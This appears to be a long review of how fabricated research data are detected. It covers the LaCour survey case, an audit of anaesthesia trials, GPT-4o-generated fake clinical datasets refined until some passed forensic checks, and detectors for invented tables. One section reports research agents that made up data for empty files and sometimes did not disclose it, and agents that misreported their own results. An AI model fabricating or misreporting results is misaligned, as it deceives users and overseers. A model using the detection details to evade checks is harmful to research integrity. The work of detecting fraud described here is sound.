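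The first ratings in LaCour's data nearly matched those in the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project, a 2012 national survey. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance. LaCour had described two separately recruited, non-random groups of voters in Los Angeles County, so there was no reason for either to match the whole country. Ratings from several other surveys differed clearly from his, as did those of the Californians in the national survey.

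The later ratings lacked the heaping that the first ones had. In the control group of the second study, 231 of 1,203 people (19%) chose exactly 50 in the first survey, but only 2% to 3% did in each later one. Only one person chose 0 in the first survey, but 38 to 45 people did in each later one. Adding random noise to the first ratings would produce both changes if the program replaced every result below 0 with 0.

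The correlations fit the same explanation. Thermometer ratings normally contain a lot of measurement error, but each later survey had a correlation of .96 or .97 with the first. The later surveys agreed slightly less well with one another. If someone had created each of them by adding fresh noise to the first ratings, the correlation between the second and third surveys would be

r₂₃ = r₁₂ × r₁₃

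which gives .972 × .959 = .932. The observed value was .931. In a genuine series the first survey has measurement error of its own, so it should not agree with the later surveys better than they agree with one another, unless its question was more reliable.

If the attitudes were real, people who first answered 50 but leaned slightly towards one side should have tended to stay on that side in later surveys. Instead, the later ratings of people who first answered 50 were almost uncorrelated with each other. In the control group, none of the 3,160 later ratings differed markedly from what adding normally distributed noise to the first rating would produce. The voters whom canvassers reached also had the same initial attitudes as those they missed, although people who are easy to reach usually differ from people who are not.

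A reader of the published paper could have questioned its high response rates, but could not have seen the heaping or the shape of the noise from means and standard deviations. Identifying the probable source of the data required a second dataset as well as LaCour's file.

Green asked *Science* to retract the paper after reading the report. LaCour defended his data in a rebuttal on 29 May 2015, but he has admitted lying about some aspects of how he collected them, according to Discover's *The Problem With Michael LaCour's Rebuttal*. The match with the national survey is disputed because Broockman and colleagues counted that survey's missing answers as 50. They also had no access to its question on same-sex marriage, LaCour's other outcome, and they stressed that no single irregularity was conclusive. The patterns in the later ratings, however, do not depend on the national survey.

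### An audit of submitted trials

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials that the journal *Anaesthesia* received between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had individual records (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%).

The journal did not choose at random which trials to request records from, so this gap can't be attributed to the records alone. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested records only when he was suspicious of a trial. He did so for 16 of 314 trials, and eight of the 16 had false data. The journal then began requesting records for every trial from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) later studied the same submissions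 in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*. They report that the journal also requested records for trials it had provisionally accepted, and they think the focus on these seven countries probably increased the yield of false data.

A fairer comparison uses only the seven countries, before and after the policy change. Carlisle's figures by country allow this, although they include two more trials with false data than his stated total.

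| Trials from the seven countries | Number | With individual records | With false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 to March 2019 | 184 | 13 (7%) | 12 (7%) |
| March 2019 to March 2020 | 126 | 108 (86%) | 50 (40%) |

The share of trials with false data rose about sixfold, which is much less than the twentyfold gap in the headline figures but still large. The submissions may have changed between the two periods, and Carlisle may have become more skilled or more suspicious. He knew who wrote each trial, and he acknowledged that experience with earlier submissions could have magnified any bias against particular countries.

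Outside the seven countries, 12 of the 29 later trials with records (41%) had false data, about the same share as inside them, so the choice of countries probably explains little of the gap. This comparison is also uncertain, because there were only 29 trials and the journal had its own reasons for asking about them.

Carlisle's term "false data" also covers more than fabrication, including impossible values, incorrect calculations and material copied from other papers. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data would have justified retraction, whether the cause was lying or incompetence. Of the 153 trials with individual records, 40 (26%) met this definition. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describe this 26% as fabricated, but Carlisle did not establish that all of them were.

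The audit also provides a rough test of Carlisle's own method for summary statistics. Applied to the baseline figures at a threshold of .01, the method flagged 12 of the 73 trials with false data (16%) and 13 of the other 453 (3%). Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, confirmed that correlations between baseline variables also make a flagged trial hard to judge from its summary.

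Some false data can be detected without individual records. One trial reported 32 rates whose numerators were all even, and 21 of the 23 p-values in another were wrong. But in the last year of the audit, individual records were available for all 35 trials that Bramley and colleagues classed as problematic, and the team could not reliably tell these trials from the others by features such as sample size or number of authors.

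Carlisle could miss problems even when he had the individual records. He missed repeated sequences of numbers in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision, when its authors explained that a medical student had made up the data. In another file, with 536 rows and 91 columns, he found copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that file, which came from a trial the journal had already published.

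### Closer simulations

Copied blocks of numbers and distances that stop at exactly 50,000 miles are crude errors. The 2024 re-analysis of the insurance file assumes that whoever fabricated the data did not expect an audit and used the easiest method. A fabricator who understood how people round, skip questions and change their answers could simulate data with fewer of these errors. Mo and colleagues warn that fabricated patient records can be statistically plausible. Hartgerink and colleagues and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their checks may help fabricators, and Hunter and colleagues plan to keep updating their tool.

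Imputation reproduced links between genes that resampling had destroyed, but most classifiers still recognised the imputed data perfectly after training on labelled examples. A screener with a single suspicious file has no such examples and has to guess which features a fabricator might have overlooked.

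## Fake clinical datasets produced by language models

In November 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published a letter in *JAMA Ophthalmology* about using GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, to fabricate individual-level data for a clinical trial that never took place. They used it with Advanced Data Analysis, a tool that lets the model write and run Python code, so it could simulate patients with a program instead of writing each number directly into a table.

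The imaginary trial compared two operations for transplanting the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Penetrating keratoplasty replaces its full thickness, while deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty leaves the innermost layers in place. Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023) reports that, in the fake data, the lamellar operation gave sharper vision with glasses and less astigmatism, an uneven curvature that blurs sight (p < .001). The researchers had asked for this result, which was wrong according to AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023). They wanted to show that such a dataset takes only minutes to make.

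### Wjst's examination of the 2023 file

The team gave the file to Matthias Wjst, a German epidemiologist. He examined it with a short program and listed seven flaws on his blog, in Science Surf's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*

No patient had a missing value. Some patient numbers appeared twice, and Wjst called the resulting "double eyes" nonsense. Names did not match the recorded sex. Surgeons had operated at weekends, although hospitals plan these operations in advance, and the dates were unevenly spread over the study period. Too many patients were 17 years old. Sharpness of vision took only five different values. In two variables, some digits appeared more often than others in the second and third positions.

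Much of the file looked normal to him. Most variables other than age had bell-shaped distributions, the complications matched the operations, and he saw no major flaw in the correlations. But he was not an eye specialist, and he wrote that a genuine clinical dataset would have helped.

Several of the seven flaws are hard to judge without one. Wjst considered a complete file impossible in real life, but honest researchers sometimes remove incomplete records before sharing their data. Eye charts have a limited number of lines, so genuine measurements of vision also take few values, and five may or may not be too few. Second digits are often uneven in genuine measurements too. The mismatched names, the weekend operations and the surplus of 17-year-olds are much harder to excuse. The surplus could have arisen if the program raised every younger age to 17. LaCour's invented ratings piled up at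 0 in a similar way.

Wjst concluded that producing a credible dataset was much harder than a news report in *Nature* had suggested. However, the file he examined had been made without any instructions to avoid signs of fabrication.

### Twenty-four more datasets

Wjst then joined the original team and five others for a larger test, reported in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They invented three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. In November 2024 they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, produce twelve datasets for these studies.

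The team ran 304 tests on the twelve datasets, looking at demographic data, last digits, correlations, outliers and the shapes of distributions. They also looked for clinically unrealistic records. They found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9% of the tests), an average of 8.6 per dataset. The table shows the flaws they considered notable.

| Flaw in the first twelve datasets | Number found |
|---|---|
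| Names that did not match the patient's sex | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Very weak correlations between study variables (r below 0.1) | 12 |
| Miscalculated ages | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 |
| Values not spread evenly enough | 4 |

The names and weekend visits were two of the flaws Wjst had found in the 2023 file. Each occurred 12 times in GPT-4o's data, probably once per dataset, so the model seems to have repeated GPT-4's mistakes consistently.

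The researchers turned their findings into detailed instructions for a customised version of the chatbot, which produced twelve "refined" datasets. In the same examination, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) showed signs of fabrication, and four of the twelve datasets passed as authentic.

Some of the refined datasets still had suspicious distribution shapes and a few other problems. A single rule can make names match sex or keep appointments off weekends, but a realistic distribution depends on what the measurements look like in real patients, which differs between variables.

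Taloni and colleagues report that the share of tests with marks fell by 29.3 percentage points, from 103 of 304 to 14 of 304, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.5 to 35.1. A standard calculation gives this interval if the tests in each set are independent, but they are not, because a single flaw in the model's output, such as dates generated without regard to the calendar, can leave a mark in every file. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall, but the interval understates the uncertainty about its size.

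The press notice for the study, Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, emphasised the four datasets that passed. Mo and colleagues go further, writing that synthetic datasets remain largely hidden from automated detection. Neither description fits the first twelve datasets, in which a third of the tests detected a problem.

### Why 4.6% is hard to interpret

The study's abstract gives no results for genuine datasets, so a reader cannot tell whether genuine data would produce more or fewer than 14 marks in 304 tests.

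Suppose the tests are independent and each dataset undergoes the same number, about 25. The table shows the expected results for twelve genuine datasets at three false positive rates per test.

| False positive rate per test | Expected marks in 304 tests | Genuine datasets expected to pass every test, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 9.3 |
| 5% | 15 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.8 |

If the tests wrongly flagged genuine data 5% of the time, a common threshold for statistical significance, genuine datasets would do about as well as the refined ones did. At 1%, the refined datasets would look suspicious as a group, and at 10% they would look cleaner than genuine ones.

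The true rate probably differs a lot between the tests. Genuine records should almost never contain a miscalculated age if a computer worked it out from the date of birth. But they can contain weak correlations, because some clinical variables are almost unrelated. Wjst, who examined the 2023 file, wrote that he would not expect vision before and after the operation to be highly correlated.

Real trials often fail such checks too. Hunter and colleagues found a possible problem in 78% of the real trials they examined, while at most eight of the twelve refined datasets (67%) failed Taloni and colleagues' examination. The two teams used different checks, so these figures do not show that the fakes were cleaner than real trials.

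The figure of four in twelve is also imprecise. Even if the datasets were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that pass would run from about 10% to 65%. All twelve datasets came from one model following one set of instructions, so other instructions could give a quite different share.

### Who made the data and who tested them

The same team made and examined the datasets. It included Wjst, the examiner of the 2023 file, who calls the study "our newest paper" in Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI*. The examiners therefore knew the files were fake, which hardly matters for a fixed calculation such as counting weekend visits. It matters more when someone has to judge whether a distribution looks suspicious or a record looks unrealistic, and it could have biased the results in either direction.

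A larger limitation is that the team wrote the instructions for the refined datasets after seeing which checks the first ones had failed. The result shows that GPT-4o could satisfy checks its users already knew, much as Neuringer's students had done with feedback. A screener who thought of a different check might have caught some of the four datasets that passed. To find out, the team would have had to keep some checks out of the instructions or send the files to examiners who had not seen the first set.

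*Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025) included genuine data from the start. To train programs that detect synthetic tables, it mixed each table's real rows with an equal number of synthetic rows. Four generators each produced a quarter of the synthetic rows.

In a large clinical trial, the other centres can serve as genuine controls. *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes a case from the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which recruited 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. One Dutch centre reported 438 participants, but a court confirmed that at least 349 had never taken part. The neurologist in charge had used the identities of real stroke patients from his clinic. Some flaws in his data resembled those in GPT-4o's files. The records showed weekend visits, which the study did not allow, and blood pressure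 and laboratory results that varied too little.

In 2021 researchers ran 838 statistical tests on every centre in that trial. The fraudulent centre was the second most unusual of the 60, and the analysis would have flagged it after about a quarter of its data had arrived, 13 months before the investigators became suspicious. The most unusual centre was honest, but its patients were exceptionally old and had complex illnesses. Testing only the fraudulent centre would not have shown that an honest one scored higher.

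Blood samples provided the final proof of fraud in the stroke study, because all those from the centre were a mixture from just a few people. GPT-4o's datasets had no such samples, and Wjst pointed out that the 2023 trial would also have had no entry in a study registry and no backup of its data. Taloni and colleagues tested only the files, so an investigation might have exposed even the four that passed.

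### Comparisons with real surgical records

Two other studies compared GPT-4o's output with real patient data. The researchers had a legitimate purpose, which was to create synthetic records that hospitals could share without exposing patients' medical histories. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, used the model to imitate the records of 6,166 surgical patients at a hospital in Seoul. Each record had 13 variables, including a case number.

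The researchers had GPT-4o generate one dataset from a written description of the variables, and another from the same description plus means, standard deviations, ranges and percentages from the real records.

| Variable | Real records | GPT-4o, description only | GPT-4o, given real statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight (kg) | 61.75 | 97.43 | 61.70 |
| Mean length of operation (hours) | 2.27 | 6.46 | 2.33 |
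| Patients with diabetes | 10.4% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| Patients given a transfusion | 5.3% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| Mean body mass index | 23.32 | 32.62 | 23.60 |

The dataset GPT-4o generated from only a description matched the real records on just two variables, sex and the case number. Although Barr and colleagues call this dataset realistic, a doctor would probably have rejected it at a glance because it put 19% of the patients in a class for people not expected to survive without an operation. The real records had nobody in that class.

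The model seems to have drawn most values evenly between a lower and an upper limit, like the invented mileages in the insurance study. Ages ranged from 18 to 89 and averaged 53.52, while heights ranged from 150 to 199 cm and averaged 174.51 cm. Both averages are almost exactly halfway between the limits. The highest body mass index was 66.2, which matches the heaviest weight in the file (149 kg) combined with the shortest height.

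When researchers gave GPT-4o the real statistics, 12 of the 13 variables in its fabricated data did not differ significantly from the genuine records. The match was close, because with more than 6,000 patients in each file, a difference in means of about 4% of a standard deviation would have been significant. It was also fairly easy to achieve, because the test compared the same figures that the researchers had supplied.

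Body mass index was the exception. It is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, so its spread depends on how strongly weight and height are correlated. Write CV for a variable's standard deviation divided by its mean, W for weight, H for height and r for their correlation. Then, approximately,

CV(BMI)² = CV(W)² + 4 CV(H)² − 4r × CV(W) × CV(H)

Barr and colleagues did not assess correlations, but this one can be estimated from their confidence intervals, which imply that body mass index had a standard deviation of about 3.6 among the real patients and 5.2 among the invented ones. Solving the equation for r gives about .55 for the real records and close to zero for GPT-4o's.

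The model had reproduced weight and height separately but not the relationship between them. The first twelve eye datasets had the same weakness. In the surgical data, comparing averages revealed the problem only because the file happened to contain a third variable calculated from weight and height.

GPT-4o did better when researchers told it which correlation to preserve. Barr, Guo and Sezgin (2025), in *Zero-Shot Generation of Synthetic Neurosurgical Data with Large Language Models*, used the records of 139 older patients who had neurosurgery in Milan. The severity of the patients' complications correlated at .57 with whether they left hospital less able to look after themselves. The researchers gave GPT-4o this figure and the statistics for each variable, and used it to generate ten datasets of the same size.

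The correlation was positive in all ten datasets, but it ranged from .18 to .77 and averaged .47. If the true value is .57, about 95% of random samples of 139 patients should have correlations between .45 and .67, and at least four of the ten datasets fell outside that range. In a larger dataset of 1,390 invented patients, where chance matters much less, the correlation was .46. The model therefore followed the instruction only approximately. The two variables were the only pair in the real data with a correlation above .5, and the researchers did not test whether the model reproduced the weaker correlations.

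The generated distributions of the continuous variables were harder to tell from the real ones. The largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions averaged 12 percentage points across the ten datasets. Two random samples of 139 patients from the same population would typically differ by about 10 points. In a small trial, a screener therefore has little chance of noticing an imperfect distribution, even with genuine data for comparison.

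The researchers generated each dataset in a new session, but some of the data overlapped between datasets, and they could not say why. Checking for such overlap could help a screener who has several suspect files, because two supposedly independent hospitals should not report the same patients.

### Newer models

The published pass rate of four in twelve is for a model from late 2024. When Igiogbe wrote about fake trials in November 2026, Taloni and colleagues' study was still the main evidence. Language models have since become much better at writing and checking code, so the study's figures probably understate what current models can do. However, Igiogbe points out that the imaginary studies were deliberately simple and that people helped the model decide how to distribute the variables. A real trial may record dozens of biological measurements at many centres, so a fabricator would have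 far more relationships to get right.

*Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data* (2026), another project with a legitimate purpose, let language models consult two standard diagnostic manuals while generating psychiatric records. These records resembled real ones more closely, both in single variables and in pairs of variables, than records generated without the manuals. Some of the relationships that GPT-4o missed may therefore be available in textbooks, without any patient data.

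In physics, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared a language model's invented measurements of an electrical short circuit with real ones. The invented voltages, currents and resistances agreed with Ohm's law to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, a computer's rounding error, so they had evidently come from a formula. The real measurements typically disagreed with the law by about 0.006 ohms, because instruments measure each quantity with a separate error. Giving the model the full experimental procedure did not solve the problem, and all the voltages it then produced were too low to show the effect under study.

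Kimuya and colleagues' test does not establish their general conclusion that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments unlike those in their training material. They described the experiment to the model but not the checks, whereas GPT-4o's eye datasets improved only after Taloni and colleagues told it what the checks had found.

Developers can also train models to refuse such work. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests for help with fabrication, plagiarism and other misconduct. The models refused 58% of the requests, and they refused 86% when the researchers added a reminder of the principles of responsible research.

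## Result tables invented by language models

A language model can invent a study's results by running a program that simulates individual records and calculates the reported figures from them, as GPT-4 did for the fake cornea trial. Figures computed this way are certain to pass consistency tests. The model can also write the finished table directly, choosing each number the same way it chooses words. That table has no records behind it, so it may fail the tests.

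For example, a program cannot answer 87.3% of 500 test questions correctly, because a score that rounds to 87.3% would require between 436.25 and 436.75 correct answers. A model that invents a percentage with one decimal place for a 500-question test has about an even chance of choosing a possible one. With 1,000 questions or more, every such percentage is possible.

Tables that a language model writes directly can still be consistent. *TAB-AUDIT*, by Shuo Huang, Yan Peng and Lizhen Qu of Monash University, studies invented tables and reprints results from two fake papers written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one, four systems each have four scores and an average, and all four averages are correct. In the other, the times for two stages of a search add up to the printed totals, and results repeated in a later table match the earlier ones. A consistency test would have found nothing wrong with either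 set of results, but two examples cannot show how often GPT-5.2 gets its arithmetic right.

### Comparing a table's numbers with its labels

Huang, Peng and Qu wanted to detect such tables from the published paper alone. They collected 1,215 recent human-written papers on natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. They then used language models to write 1,173 fake papers on similar topics, 976 with GPT-4o and 197 with GPT-5.2. The fake papers discussed real research, but their results did not come from any experiment.

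Their main feature is based on the idea that a model can easily imitate the headings and row labels of a scientific table, but not the numbers that real experiments produce. To measure this, a program first makes two text versions of the table. One keeps the title, headings and labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers, split into separate digits.

A second language model, called the observer, then reads both versions. It writes nothing, but calculates how probable each item of text was, given the items before it. The program summarises these probabilities as the perplexity:

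PPL = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where n is the number of items. If the observer considered all ten digits equally likely every time, the perplexity would be 10. More predictable text has a lower perplexity.

The last step compares the two versions:

D = PPL(digits) − PPL(labels)

f = sign(D) × ln(1 + |D|)

If the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the labels have a perplexity of 8, D is 4 and f is about 1.6. A high value means the numbers are much harder to predict than the labels. Comparing two parts of the same table reduces the influence of its topic, since an unusual subject can make the whole table hard to predict. Each paper's score is the median over its tables, so a single invented table in an otherwise genuine paper may go unnoticed.

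Other features can be computed without a language model. Some describe the table's shape, such as how many rows and columns it has, and others describe patterns in its numbers. These patterns differed between the human papers and GPT-4o's.

| Average per table | Human papers | GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Rows where one number is the percentage change between two others | 36% | 17% |
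| Share of numbers equal to the most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The first two rows measure arithmetic coherence. Researchers often print an improvement next to the two scores it comes from, and GPT-4o did so less often. Omitting the improvement is not an error, so a consistency test would not flag it. The measure may also partly reflect table size, because a longer row contains more sets of three numbers that could match by chance.

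GPT-4o's tables were also too tidy, with more repeated values and more columns whose values steadily rose or fell. But individual tables varied widely in both groups, so Huang, Peng and Qu trained classifiers to combine the features. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, performed best.

### The fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

The researchers trained their classifiers only on human papers and GPT-4o's fakes, then tested them on new papers from both models. They set each threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. The results below use GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the observer. Four of the rows use logistic regression, a simpler classifier that adds up weighted features.

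| Features and classifier | AUROC, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o papers caught | GPT-5.2 papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, random forest | 0.987 | 0.883 | 93% | 22% |
| All features, logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.825 | 86% | 6% |
| Four perplexity features, logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.855 | 37% | 17% |
| Table shape only, logistic regression | 0.963 | Not reported | 85% | Not reported |
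| Main feature only, logistic regression | 0.637 | Not reported | 14% | Not reported |

An AUROC of 0.883 is still good by Hartgerink's standards, but at the chosen threshold the random forest caught only 43 of 197 GPT-5.2 papers, compared with 182 of 195 GPT-4o papers. It wrongly flagged 11 of 203 human papers in each test. GPT-5.2's papers still tended to score as more suspicious than human ones, but most fell below the threshold.

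The two logistic regressions suggest why. Adding the features for shape and number patterns to the perplexity features raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.986 for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 0.855 to 0.825 for GPT-5.2. The classifier had probably learned some patterns in GPT-4o's output that were absent from GPT-5.2's.

Screeners could retrain the classifier on fakes from each new model, but they may not know which model a fabricator used. In a further test with only the perplexity features, Huang, Peng and Qu tried nine combinations of training data and observer, and the AUROC for GPT-5.2 papers ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. No combination was best for every generator. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the 22% may be too high or too low for them.

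Three doctoral students in computer science did worse than the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.66 when judging 25 invented and 25 real tables. The comparison is unequal because the students saw each table on its own, while the classifier had trained on 1,490 labelled papers and could use every table in a paper. The students' figure is also imprecise because there were only three of them.

### Invented results or machine-written tables

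Language models wrote all the fake papers in the experiment, and people wrote all the genuine ones. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise tables that a model laid out, whether or not the results were real. The results for individual features support this. Table shape alone reached an AUROC of 0.963, although the number of rows and columns has little to do with whether anyone ran an experiment. The main feature, which is meant to detect invented numbers, reached only 0.637 with GPT-2 as the observer and 0.794 with the best of the three observers.

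Many researchers now use language models to help write papers, and some will have a model arrange real results in a table. *TAB-AUDIT* includes no such papers, so its false positive rate for them is unknown. Testing whether it detects invented results or only machine-written tables would require machine-written tables of both real and invented results.

The false positive rate also seems to depend on where the papers come from. The random forest flagged 17 (1.2%) of 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. At a 5% false positive rate, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. The threshold came from recent preprints, and published conference papers evidently score lower. Nobody knows whether any of the 17 contains invented results.

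Even so, the experiment is evidence that a screen of published figures can detect some fabrication without the raw data. The argument from simulation covers consistency tests and sampling tests, but this screen is a reference comparison that learned what tables in one field normally look like. It might still recognise the layout of a table computed from a simulated experiment, but the numbers would contain the simulation's variation. Huang, Peng and Qu did not test such tables, or tables from other fields, which follow different conventions.

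### Research agents that report results they did not obtain

Language models also invent results when nobody has asked them to. A research agent is a model that can run code, read and write files, and produce a report with little supervision. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) used three tasks with empty or badly incomplete data files to test agents built on seven models. The honest response was to report that the analysis was impossible.

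One file should have contained sensor readings from industrial machines but had only column headings. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, named four machines that were not in the file and recommended a maintenance schedule.

The agents generated synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and failed to disclose it in 13 of those. GPT-5.2 was the only model that never generated any. The original instructions forbade the agents to stop because of missing data. When the researchers removed that instruction, the agents still generated data in 35 of 63 runs, but the number of undisclosed cases fell to two.

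Yang and colleagues found the invented data by tracing each report back to the source file and the record of the agent's actions. The reports were plausible and internally consistent. In the sensor task, even the script that generated the data resembled an ordinary step in preparing a file for analysis. The researchers also tried using a language model to score the benchmark's tasks, which also cover other kinds of misconduct. Its accuracy stayed below 85%, even with a checklist and the full record.

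Other agents had real results but reported them wrongly. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 135 papers on open scientific problems. A language model compared each paper with its code and logs and found numbers that contradicted those records in 85 papers. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, then traced individual numbers from 18 of these submissions to the agents' result files. Of 211 reported results, 158 came from the right place in those files. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, such as a standard deviation that the submission presented as an average error. The remaining six did not appear, though an agent may have calculated some without saving them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that unsupported numbers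 are usually real results attached to the wrong experiment or quantity.

Their control weakens that conclusion. When they replaced reported numbers with deliberately wrong ones, 88% of those also appeared somewhere in the files. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 47 would have appeared there by coincidence, which matches the number observed. Some cases do look like mix-ups, such as a paper that reported the older method's score of 0.9992 as the new method's. Others could be coincidences. One paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, and the only match in the files was a step that took 1.57 seconds.

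Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that looks for a result with the right value and a matching description. It confirmed 85 of the 211 results, and human checkers agreed with 78 of those. But 80 of the 126 results it could not confirm were also traceable, so its failure to confirm a number is poor evidence that an agent invented it.

A confirmed number can also rest on invented data, because the program checks only whether the paper matches the result files. If an agent simulates sensor readings, analyses them and saves the output, its files will support every number in its report. To discover the fabrication, someone has to open the original data file and see that it is empty.

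## How much a passed or failed screen should change a judgement

Most readers of a paper cannot open its original data file and have only the result of a screen to go on. How far that result should move their opinion depends on the screen's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of fabricated studies among those it checks. Bayes' rule combines the three:

P(fabricated | flag) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

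where s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate.

Hartgerink and colleagues give an example in which 2% of studies are fabricated, and a screen catches all of them but also flags 5% of genuine studies. Of 1,000 studies, the screen would flag the 20 fabricated ones and 49 of the 980 genuine ones, so only 20 of the 69 flagged studies, or 29%, would be fabricated. About seven in ten flags would therefore be false. The researchers reverse the proportions when they describe this as about one false detection in three.

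Real screens miss many fabrications. The best variance analysis in the anchoring experiment caught 23%. If its false positive rate is 1% and 200 of 10,000 studies are fabricated, it will flag 46 fabricated studies and 98 genuine ones, so a flag raises the probability of fabrication from 2% to 32%. Of the 9,856 studies that pass, 154 are fabricated, so a pass lowers the probability only to 1.6%.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by s/f, here 23, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), here 0.78. With a false positive rate this low, a pass halves the odds only if the screen catches about half of all fabrications.

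The 1% false-positive rate is only an illustration. None of the 36 genuine datasets was flagged, but the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. At that rate, a flag would raise the probability of fabrication from 2% to only 5.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to test about 300 genuine datasets and get no flags.

The base rate is uncertain too. The 2% is the share of scientists who admit to fabrication or falsification, and the share of studies with fabricated or falsified data could be higher or lower. Crone cites a review in which journals had retracted only 0.82 of every 10,000 psychology articles for misconduct, but that figure includes only discovered cases. Carlisle, by contrast, found false data, though not always fabrication, in 44% of the *Anaesthesia* trials for which he had individual records.

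The table shows what a screen with 23% sensitivity would imply at three base rates.

| Base rate | After a flag, if 1% of genuine studies fail | After a flag, if 8% of genuine studies fail | After a pass, if 1% of genuine studies fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| 2% | 32% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 91% | 55% | 25% |

A flagged study is therefore far more likely to be fabricated if people already had reasons other than the flag to doubt it than if it was flagged in a sweep of the whole literature. If the flag is what prompted an investigation, treating it as further evidence would count it twice.

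Several flags can mislead in a similar way. Two independent flags from screens this good would raise the probability of fabrication from 2% to about 92%, but screens often detect the same feature of the data. If an honest author labels standard errors as standard deviations, groups of 25 people will appear to vary only a fifth as much as they did. Effect sizes calculated from the table will then be five times too large, and Carlisle's test may flag the groups as too different, so one labelling mistake can trigger two screens.

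### Retracted papers and similar papers

Crone tried several screens on 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabrication or falsification, and on 366 control papers. The controls mostly came from the same journals and years and used similar methods.

| Result | Retracted papers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Pairs of mean and standard deviation that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
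| p-values with a minor error | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with an error that changed their significance | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Papers flagged by the reversed Fisher method | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size (d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The GRIM percentages correspond to about 17 failures among 831 means in the retracted papers and 9 among 596 in the controls. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if these rates are accurate, a failed mean would raise a 2% probability of fabrication to less than 3%.

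Crone had to estimate many group sizes by dividing the total sample equally and rounding down, and suggests that wrong sizes may have hidden some impossible means. Wrong sizes should more often make correct means look impossible. For example, thirteen whole-number scores that add up to 54 have a mean that rounds to 4.15, but no twelve whole-number scores do, so a checker who assumed twelve would reject the correct mean. A pass rate of 98% would therefore be surprising if many sizes were wrong, unless the groups were so large that almost any mean would pass.

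The retracted papers contained fewer misreported p-values than the controls. Crone suggests that fabricators may report more carefully, or may choose the p-values they want, and that a paper without errors could be a subtle hint of fabrication. The hint would be very weak. Among papers with results that statcheck could read, 44% of the retracted ones had no minor error, compared with 34% of the controls, so finding no minor error would raise a 2% probability of fabrication to about 2.6%.

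Only effect size separated the two groups in the expected direction. Crone measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. There were enough figures to compare the effects in 36 retracted papers with those in each paper's own controls. The retracted paper's effects were significantly larger in 19 of the 36 cases (53%).

The 53% sensitivity has no matching false positive rate, because Crone did not test each control paper in turn as if it were the suspect. If the false positive rate were the nominal 5%, a flag would raise a 2% prior probability of fabrication to 18%. The rate is probably higher, because effects within one paper share methods and participants, and an honest paper with an unusually strong manipulation would also fail. If the rate were 25%, a flag would raise the same 2% only to 4%.

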